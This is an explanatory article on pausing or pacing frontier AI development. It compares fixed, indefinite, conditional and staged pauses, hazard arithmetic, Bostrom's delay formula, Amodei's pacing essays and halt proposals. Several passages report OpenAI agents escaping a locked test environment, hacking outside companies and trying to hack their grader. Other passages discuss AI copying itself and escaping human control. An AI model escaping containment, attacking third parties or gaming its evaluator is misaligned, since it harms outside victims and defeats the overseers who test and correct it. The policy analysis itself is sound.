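# Short, Indefinite and Staged Pauses in Frontier AI Development: Length, Risk Reduction and How a Pause Ends

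## Kinds of pause and the ways a pause can end

A pause in frontier AI development is a deliberate halt to making the most capable AI models more capable. Which models count as "frontier" changes over time. In 2023 people tended to draw the line at models that took more computing power to train than OpenAI's GPT-4, and by December 2026 companies sell far stronger ones to anybody. Supporters of a pause think AI may become dangerous faster than its makers learn to control it. Opponents fear that a halt would sacrifice benefits, help less careful rivals or end in a rush. Much of the disagreement is about how long the halt would last and how it would end, which the word "pause" leaves open. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post recapping a 2023 online debate, reports that David Manheim, who argued for a pause, came away thinking that many opponents had been attacking something its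 supporters never wanted.

### Four kinds

A fixed-term pause ends on a date set in advance. The standard example is the pause proposed in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published in March 2023. The letter asked AI companies to hold off on their next big models for six months. Compliance was voluntary, and the pause would have ended automatically after the six months.

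An indefinite moratorium has no end date, but it may have stated conditions for ending. The same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". A legal ban would apply even to companies that would never have signed a letter. But it would cover less work than the 2023 request, because labs could keep improving models that fall short of superintelligence, wherever that line turns out to be.

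A conditional pause lasts until a stated condition is met. In Manheim's version, governments would hold back new frontier models until they had set up a monitoring agency similar to the US Food and Drug Administration. Small models would get a fast track, and countries that refused either to cooperate or to regulate their own companies would face limits on chip exports. Read literally, the superintelligence statement is conditional too, but it requires a scientific consensus, which nobody can schedule, whereas a government can found an agency by passing a law and hiring staff. A conditional pause is close to an indefinite one when its conditions are outside anyone's control.

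A slowdown limits the speed of development without halting it. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The slowdown would begin with Anthropic alone, then extend to companies across the democracies and, if possible, to authoritarian states. The proposal sets no end date.

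"Pacing" has since become the usual word for this, but it is used loosely. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, tried to make it more precise with an if-then rule. Experts would first set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building their successors. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would steer its staff and chips towards serving customers, new applications or safety work. Under this rule, AI might still improve much faster than it did in 2026, though more slowly than automated research could otherwise make possible.

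Any of these pauses can also involve only one company. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company can pause this way without a treaty or inspectors, but it can also end the pause on its own.

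### What carries on in the meantime

Almost everyone who proposes a pause would keep existing AI running. Participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed that smaller models and new uses of existing ones could continue, either freely or under a regulator. The distinction between what stops and what continues is easiest to see in how a lab uses its compute, the chips, data centers and electricity that run AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for pacing AI, divides a lab's compute among three uses: serving customers, making stronger models ("capability research") and making models less likely to do harm ("safety research"). The paper's starting scenario assumes, without surveying real labs, that half the compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

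A pause sets the first of those numbers to zero, which frees half the compute. Gan studies two versions, which differ in how the freed half is used. In one, which comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all compute goes to customers, so safety research on those chips stops too. In the other, the freed half goes to safety research, whose share rises from 5 to 55 percent, while customers keep what they had. Both count as pauses, but the second is harder to inspect because an inspector has to tell safety research from capability research when the two run on the same kind of chip.

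Government export controls have meanwhile had nearly the opposite effect of a pause in development, which normally doesn't affect customers' access to existing models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models had gone offline for several weeks, cutting off customers, so that the company could comply with the controls.

### Four endings

The simplest ending is expiry on a set date, after which companies may train stronger models again, whether or not anyone has learned anything. *Pause For Thought* gives the usual complaint about the six-month proposal, that the world would end up roughly where it started, except that better chips would have accumulated and would allow a sudden jump (an "overhang"). One answer is to choose the dates more carefully. In what the recap calls a surgical pause, the leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for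 slightly less time than their rivals need to catch up. If China were two years behind, the pause would last a little under two years. But perhaps nobody will know when AI is about to become dangerous or how long the lead is, and supporters can only suggest erring on the side of caution about both.

A pause can also end when someone decides that the conditions for ending it have been met. This requires a person or body with the authority to decide, and a test. Manheim's regulator might test whether a new model can hack computers or spread copies of itself. The superintelligence statement does not specify who would judge whether there is scientific consensus or public support. Once the decision is made, development can resume all at once or in limited steps with a check before each. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scheme for an international pause, uses limited steps.

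A temporary pause can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Officials may keep renewing it, or the conditions for lifting it may stay just out of reach, until people stop asking when it will end. Matthew Barnett raised this possibility in the 2023 debate, citing the ban on above-ground nuclear tests as a supposedly temporary measure that stuck. His other example was nuclear power, which became so strictly regulated that construction of new plants nearly ceased for decades. A licensing agency can therefore produce a permanent halt without anyone declaring one.

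A pause can also collapse, through cheating or through politics. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of an agreement between two leading AI powers, describes a verified pause in which each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. A country that secretly trains outside those clusters can reach the frozen frontier and pass it, and its rival then has limited time to respond. Because chips keep accumulating while the frontier stands still, the secret advance takes less time the longer the pause has lasted.

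A pause can end through political reversal, without any cheating, when governments that backed it change their minds or lose an election to its opponents. Nora Belrose, who opposed pausing in the 2023 debate, expected pressure to build as countries outside the agreement caught up, until the pausing countries lifted their restrictions abruptly. Barnett thought drift and collapse were two outcomes of the same problem, since an indefinite pause would either break down or need increasingly harsh international pressure to continue.

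Expiry, breach and reversal can all lead to an uncontrolled unpause, a restart with no limit on how fast development proceeds. Only a decision about conditions has such a limit built in, and only if the conditions cover the speed of the restart as well as its date.

### Hazard, and the part of it that a pause stops

To compare a pause of six months with one of ten years, it helps to have a measure of danger that takes time into account. The usual one is the hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan takes the catastrophe to be an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Hazard adds up over time. At 1 percent a month for a year, the cumulative hazard, written H, is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is

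P = 1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 percent. The answer comes out slightly below 12 percent because each month's danger counts only if the world has survived the months before it. Over a year the correction is trivial. Over ten years H reaches 1.2, which cannot be a probability, and the formula gives 70 percent.

The 1 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, which gave it as an example of a cap on the existential risk that one company may create in a month. Hazards from separate companies also add together, so if four companies each created the maximum allowed risk for a year, H would be 0.48 and the probability about 38 percent. In its example of development at full speed, the group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent over a takeoff period of a year and a half, the time from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually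 all cognitive work. That corresponds to an H of about 1.39, or nearly 8 percent a month on average. All of these figures rest on judgments rather than measurements.

Gan follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in distinguishing two sources of hazard. State hazard comes from keeping an existing model in use. The model could act against its developers' intentions in any month it remains in use, and a more capable model is more dangerous per month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast. Gan compares state hazard to the risk a mountaineer faces each day at altitude, and step hazard to the risk of each stretch climbed. OpenAI's July incident comes close to an example of step hazard, since the agents that broke out were running on models the company had not yet released.

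During a pause, no lab takes the next step in capability, so step hazard is zero. But existing models still answer customers and run as agents, so the monthly state hazard stays the same. A slowdown helps even less here, because the lab still takes every step but spreads the steps over more months of state hazard. Cutting state hazard directly would require withdrawing models already in use. Manheim was surprised to find a group in 2023 that wanted to do this and return to the time before GPT-4.

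As an invented example, suppose the current model adds 0.002 of hazard a month and the step to its successor adds 0.05. A lab that takes the step today incurs 0.05. A lab that waits a year first incurs another 12 × 0.002 = 0.024, for a total of 0.074, so waiting by itself makes things slightly worse. To offset the added hazard by the time the successor exists, safety research during that year would have to cut the step hazard from 0.05 to 0.026, or by nearly half. This calculation leaves out the research's effect on later models, which could be the larger benefit. Still, a pause by itself only postpones step hazard, so its value depends on what people do with the time.

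### From the 2023 letter to the calls of September 2026

The March 2023 letter, which proposed a six-month pause, drew thousands of signatures. According to the overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the signers included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign. In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate on pausing. Everyone in the debate thought AI was dangerous, but *Pause For Thought* reports that the organizers could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. Many participants had still signed the letter as a compromise between their actual positions. Those ranged from Belrose's opposition to any pause to Rob Bensinger's support for a total stop, which might gain a few decades according to the recap.

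In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It argues that society may need more time, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. An early version of the page listed 1,171 signatures, and the count later passed 1,300. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

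The letter's signers did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi credited much of the letter's support to that choice, since people could sign even if they thought it was too early to act. The signers disagreed about what might come later. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signed was against stopping at all. A tally that thezvi reprinted, using LinkedIn for the headcounts, put the signers at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, with senior people heavily overrepresented.

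By September some of the leaders wanted to use the option. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Pachocki on 6 September as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Three days later Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated recent incidents. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours all four of the biggest labs favored a slower pace.

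Amodei wanted a slowdown in the strict sense. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, rejected stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". The White House had already taken the opposite course from a slowdown. AI company leaders met President Trump there on 29 September, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting the companies police themselves.

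## The case for a short pause

Supporters of a short delay accept that AI is dangerous and that safety researchers need more time. They expect less from the later months of a delay than supporters of a long one do, because they think researchers learn most in the first months after they get models like the ones people fear. They also argue that a leading developer that keeps waiting eventually loses its lead, possibly to a less careful rival, and that people die in the meantime of diseases that better AI might have cured. Since the benefits of waiting shrink while the harms add up, they conclude that development should resume at some point, probably an early one.

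### The surgical pause

The surgical pause grew out of complaints about the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter requested. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, listed these complaints in *Pause For Thought*. Most people expected AI companies to spend more than six months preparing for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might not have delayed anything. If it did, it would mostly have held back the companies that cared about safety, while letting China catch up by six months. Alexander thought the pause would provide extra time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, but that the proposal made poor use of that time because such research goes better with more advanced models to experiment on.

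A surgical pause would begin when AI is about to become dangerous, giving researchers the most advanced models they can study in relative safety. In Alexander's example, China is two years behind and the West pauses for 1.9999 years, which would leave the West about 53 minutes ahead. Nobody would time a pause that precisely, and Alexander admitted that the idea was more a plea to be strategic than a worked-out plan. But the example also assumes that a lead is worthless once the pause is over. A lab that has used up its whole lead can't stop again if its next model has an unforeseen problem.

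Alexander had another reason to keep any pause short, unrelated to China. He thought AI had about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world. He also thought that without AI, humanity had a better than even chance of dying out or declining steeply within a century, for example through engineered diseases or through stagnation and tyranny. Spread evenly over the century, a 50 percent chance is a risk of about 0.7 percent a year. A two-year pause would then add a risk of 1.4 percent, so it would reduce the total risk if it cut the danger from AI from 20 percent to below 19. A fifty-year pause would add 29 percent, more than the entire danger from AI. The inputs are one blogger's guesses, and the calculation treats decline as equally bad as extinction. Alexander also expected these other dangers to take a few generations to become critical, so a short pause would add even less risk than this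 calculation suggests.

The surgical pause is also practical because the leading lab could do it alone. Alexander noted that OpenAI and an earlier incarnation of DeepMind had promised something similar, with "varying levels of believability". Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls this a frontrunner "burning" its lead and considers it one of the more attractive kinds of pause. It needs no regulator or enforcement, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom also wrote that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was a small number of months. A lab acting alone in 2026 could therefore have paused for only a few months, far less than the two years in Alexander's example. If American and Chinese projects were neck and neck, there might be no lead to use. Bostrom suggests that both countries could then suspend large training runs for a fixed period,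 perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centers were idle.

### An extra year or two

In September 2026, Amodei agreed with Alexander that timing matters. He thought that pausing in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He wrote that studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can act coherently as agents, deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can watch them go wrong and learn why. Amodei believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment. The public would also have longer to decide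 how it wants AI used.

Two things had made this urgent for Amodei. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and in OpenAI's July incident the escaped agents had worked together as a swarm and even tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If such a swarm's capability is roughly the critical level he has in mind, an extra year would at least double the time available for research. Both the forecast and the "year or two" are his own judgments.

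Amodei was arguing for a slowdown, not a halt, so the extra year or two would build up gradually as companies took longer over each model. Anthropic immediately committed to only one part of the plan, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. This makes promises easier to check but doesn't by itself slow development. Limits on speed would come later, through coordination among companies, and Amodei expected some of that coordination to need government help because of legal obstacles.

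The time available has the same upper limit as in a surgical pause. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei's essay argues democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks the projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid and, even if nothing went wrong with alignment, could put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

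A longer lead would allow a longer delay, and part of the September essay is about protecting the lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. China's commerce ministry objected within two days. The measures that give American labs more time may also make China less willing to take part in the last step of Amodei's plan, which is coordination with authoritarian governments.

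In his second essay, published at the end of November, Amodei called a halt infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build AI safely. The worry about authoritarian states would largely disappear if China stopped too and inspectors could confirm it. The lost benefits would still count against a halt, and they would grow with its length. His critics disagree most with his confidence that companies can build AI safely.

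### What waiting costs people alive today

Amodei's interest in the benefits of AI is partly personal, because his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Bostrom asks how long a delay is justified given such losses, aiming to maximize how long and how well people now alive can expect to live. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He therefore thinks developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than Russian roulette, since the patient would also die without the operation.

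He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching is better when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same sum would put the limit at 33 percent.

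Of course, nobody has to choose between now and never. Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall while safety researchers work and asks when to stop waiting. Suppose that launching today would carry a risk p₀ and that safety work shrinks the risk at a continuous rate r per year. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate today (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best delay is then

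t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The idea behind the formula is simple. Each extra year of waiting removes some risk from the launch, but some people die before they can benefit from it. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the second effect outweighs the first. The table gives the best delay for some sample values, with the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year along the top.

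| Risk if launched today | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Most of these delays are under ten years, which is also Bostrom's general conclusion, because very fast safety work finishes quickly and very slow work usually isn't worth waiting for. Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow but still worth waiting for. If the risk is enormous and safety work makes almost no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

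Bostrom then varies the assumptions. The best delay usually gets longer if people care less about the distant future or dislike risking the years they already have. It gets shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better, or if policy gives extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. The largest change would come from effective anti-aging medicine developed without superintelligence. If age-related decline were going to fall by 90 percent within five years, no more people would die during a 50-year wait than would now die during a wait of less than ten years.

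In a further version, Bostrom separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he deliberately leaves loosely defined, from any pause between having it and deploying it widely. The best pause once AGI exists is often a few months or a few years, because he expects safety work to go fastest when researchers first have the real system to study. When he adds safety tests, the launch date depends on the results, coming sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The typical wait is still a year or two, unless the system was very dangerous to begin with.

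These arguments support an immediate pause only if AGI-ready systems already exist. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to speed up before AGI and pause afterwards, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Amodei wants to slow down before AGI as well, because he thinks the models of 2026 already justify taking more time. Both think a month of delay is worth more later than earlier, but Amodei would start the delay sooner.

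Bostrom's numbers also count only people now alive. He notes that his 2003 work found that very long delays could in theory be best for all future generations together, if the delays made human survival more likely. So a reader could accept every figure in the table and still want to wait much longer. Bostrom also sets aside stranger possibilities, such as digital minds with moral status, and his models assume that somebody can choose the launch date, with no rival companies or governments. He lists many ways a real pause could backfire, including work moving to less careful countries and a temporary halt that never ends, and he says that the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

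### When the lead runs out before the work is done

The length of a pause timed by a rival's lag has no connection to how long the safety work takes. China's lag depends on things like its chips, its engineers and what its spies can steal, while the time needed for safety work depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If the lead is four months and the work takes four years, a surgical pause ends with most of the work undone. If the lead is two years and the work takes six weeks, a pause that strictly follows the rule continues for nearly two years after the work is finished.

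Bostrom's formula has the opposite gap, since it includes the speed of safety work but leaves out rivals. Suppose, as an invented example in which both matter, that launching today carries a 50 percent risk and that safety work halves the risk every year. The best delay in the table is then 3.9 years, which lowers the risk to about 3 percent. A leader only four months ahead would have to launch at about 40 percent risk or lose its lead. A short pause looks better if safety work is much more productive in the first months than later, as Bostrom expects, but it would have to be extraordinarily productive to lower the risk to 3 percent in four months.

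The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, made a similar objection to Amodei on 1 December 2026, the day after his second essay appeared. Amodei had written that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". In the group's reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that very small risk requires "many years of slowdown". The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down for that long would probably take an international agreement. Lifland didn't think the field was "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with the companies' plans to use AI to speed up the research.

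Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how low the risk should be. In September Amodei said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A fall from 50 percent to 10 percent would be a great reduction, but the remaining risk would be far from very small. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would be enough from how little the second essay covers international coordination, but concedes that Amodei never explicitly says so. If the goal is very small risk, Amodei needs either faster safety progress than Lifland expects or more time than the lead allows. Neither "many years" nor "a year or two" is based on a measured rate of safety progress.

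A short pause can also delay dangerous capabilities by much less than its own length. Lifland's group estimated the effect of delaying a pretraining run, the long first stage of training a model, by six weeks while other research continued. Dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later at the median, though the group thought this slightly too low. The estimate depends on judgments about how AI research works, but a small effect makes sense because researchers who can't start the big run can still improve their methods for a later one. A pause meant to gain six weeks would have to stop that work as well.

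Several writers answer that the American lead is longer than a few months, or easier to extend. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States leads China by a few months in research but by several years in compute, of which it has about nine times as much. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, the United States could use some of its lead for safety work and still keep up with China, or even pull further ahead. The argument supports a slowdown better than a halt, because extra chips don't speed up a lab's capability research while that research is stopped. Parrack also assumes that pacing improves safety and examines only whether the United States can do it without falling behind China.

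Slowing American AI development might slow China's as well. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, note that Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, training their own models on the outputs, and could also steal models and methods. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy. But theft could quickly erase the American lead, and Parrack thinks American labs are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state. Slower development would give the labs time to improve their security, and part of any pause might have to be spent doing so, because the pause depends on keeping that lead.

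The length of the lead is also hard to estimate. Bauschard points out that one country can be ahead in the best models while another is ahead in robots or in using AI in factories. A pause based on the gap between chatbots could be too long if the lead that matters is in military drones. He adds that a large American lead might make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict that the lead was supposed to deter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But he considers even the best current safety practice at Anthropic woefully inadequate, so in his view having time for those precautions doesn't settle whether they would be enough.

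Lifland would try to remove the limit. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the US government looked for ways to slow China down. In that case, the time available for safety work would again depend on how far China was behind.

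## The case for a halt until safety is shown

A pause timed by the calendar or by a rival's progress ends whether or not anyone has learned to make stronger AI safe. Supporters of an open-ended halt would instead wait until the safety work is done. The halt wouldn't have to be long, since governments could lift it after two years if the work went well. When the evidence is unclear, a fixed-term pause ends unless people who want more time negotiate an extension, while an open-ended halt continues until people who want to resume persuade the others that resuming is safe.

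### Why supporters won't name a date

Nobody knows how long alignment will take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a rough guess in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), a reply to that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause. AI had taken more than 60 years to get from first idea to its 2023 capabilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. One research field's history is a poor guide to how long another will need, so the 30 years is hardly a forecast, but the letter's six months has no better basis. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, add that alignment research lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving its known problems with confidence.

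AI companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI do it. MIRI researchers consider this a gamble because early human-level systems might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also have to trust the safety work of systems that might be misaligned. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that the companies' plan might work if they were much more careful than they are now, and that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They would still prepare for a long halt, because leaders can shorten one later if the alignment work turns out to be easy.

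An error with superintelligence might also be impossible to undo. In most fields people try something, fail and fix it, but Yudkowsky argues that nobody would be alive to learn from this failure. In *Stop!*, a plea to AI developers, the technology investor Geoff Ralston (2026) argues that AI systems could copy themselves by the million and act too fast for people to respond. Testing weaker models first helps only if the stronger ones behave similarly. According to Reed's interview with the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, experiments on frontier models can only approach superintelligence from below. A lab could therefore have a perfect record with every model up to human level and still not know what the next one would do.

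Supporters of a halt oppose waiting until AI is nearly dangerous, as in a surgical pause, because they doubt that anyone will recognize the moment. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) gives this as a reason to stop soon. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. Halting before a dangerous model exists also requires much less intrusive inspection, because governments only have to control training. Once such a model exists, they also have to control how people run it.

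Scher and colleagues call even a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI unacceptable, since society takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. Both numbers are judgments, and neither is enough by itself to justify a halt lasting decades. If the risk today is 10 percent, the longest wait the simplest version of Bostrom's formula can justify is about 19 months, however fast or slow the safety work goes. If the risk is 50 percent, the limit is just under ten years. Supporters of a halt lasting decades therefore have to give weight to future generations, whom the formula leaves out, believe that the risk is even higher, or reject this way of trading risks against benefits.

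Supporters of a halt also think the lost benefits would be smaller than they look. Ralston would keep developing specialized systems, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Irving told Reed that society could spend years learning to use existing models better. But neither kind of AI is likely to deliver everything Bostrom expects of superintelligence.

### Slowing down in the fog

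The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, in fog so thick that nobody in the car knows where the edge is. He thinks Amodei's September essay amounted to slowing to about 50, when the driver needs to stop.

After Amodei's second essay, Häggström thought that even 50 kilometers an hour had been too generous a figure for the car's new speed. In the essay, Anthropic committed to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, though he thinks the true number may be much lower. Six waits add up to 84 days, so he revised the speed to 85 kilometers an hour.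 He also assumes that no progress happens during the waits, although a lab could continue its research with older models.

Amodei would like the whole industry to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend the period. Häggström calculates that six such waits would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. He objects that Anthropic won't wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that, and he sides with people who want the labs to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Scher and colleagues expect less from stopping alone, and estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused by itself.

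The fog comparison assumes that driving slowly doesn't help the driver see the edge. *Stop AI Now*, an online essay that also compares AI to a vehicle heading for a hidden cliff, allows that a driver going very slowly could see far enough ahead to stop. Whether slowing is enough therefore depends on how much warning there is. Slowing can work if tests reveal dangerous behavior at least one model before it becomes uncontrollable, and companies stop when they see it. If the behavior first appears in the model that escapes control, slowing only delays the loss of control. Amodei's plan relies on the first possibility, and supporters of a halt don't want to risk everyone's life on it.

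"Pacing" can also mean avoiding a sharp acceleration without slowing down. Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared AI development to a car going 65 miles an hour. He took "pause" to mean stepping on the brakes and "pace" to mean not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car to 10,000.

### PauseAI's proposal

The campaign group PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty. Under its October 2024 proposal (PauseAI, 2024), an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and the release of new models. It would allow a general-purpose model more powerful than GPT-4 only if its safety could be guaranteed and there were strong democratic control. A model counts as more powerful if it has over a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model),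 uses over 10²⁵ computing operations in training, or is expected to outperform GPT-4. Unless they met the two conditions for approval, new models would now have to be less powerful than those already on sale.

The pause has no set length. PauseAI says in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that it should continue until there is broad consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. The page lists thirteen ways a pause could fail, including starting too early, lasting too long and driving development underground. PauseAI considers starting too late the most likely failure.

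Some of PauseAI's replies to objections explain why it prefers a condition to a date. One objection is that careless companies may catch up with careful ones during a pause. PauseAI thinks this would be a fair objection to a pause of fixed length, because the careless companies could build whatever they liked when it expired. Their catching up matters less if they have to show that a model is safe first. PauseAI gives a similar answer to the worry that chips would accumulate during a pause, and it would also pause some work on better hardware.

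Some of PauseAI's other replies are weaker. One objection is that researchers need stronger models to learn about safety. PauseAI answers that its proposed agency could approve certain training runs if it could assure their safety, but according to the objection, researchers can't learn how to assure safety without those runs. The group also expects governments to adopt a compromise instead of its full proposal, and admits that this could be worse than no pause, for example if one country stopped while less careful ones continued. Its remedy is to be clear and consistent about what it wants, but that gives it little control over what legislators do.

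### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a much more detailed proposal in November 2025. Their draft agreement would begin with the United States and China, then bring in as many other countries as possible. Its main limits are on computing operations, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
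|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Requires approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, and only approved methods |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Training an older model further, with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Running existing models | Allowed |
| Research on better general-purpose AI, better AI chips or training across scattered sites | Banned or monitored |
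| AI for specific uses, such as drug discovery | Allowed and encouraged |

An agency could make exceptions for purposes such as safety tests and medical technology. The limits are best guesses meant to be revised. The upper limit is deliberately low, and developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it by mid-2025. To enforce the limits, countries would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

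The ban on research makes a long halt possible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² after a little over four years. Anyone with 16 of the chips could then train it in a week without telling an inspector. This problem is probably negligible in a six-month pause but not in a halt lasting decades. The draft therefore restricts what scientists may study and publish, and its agency would interview researchers and monitor where they work.

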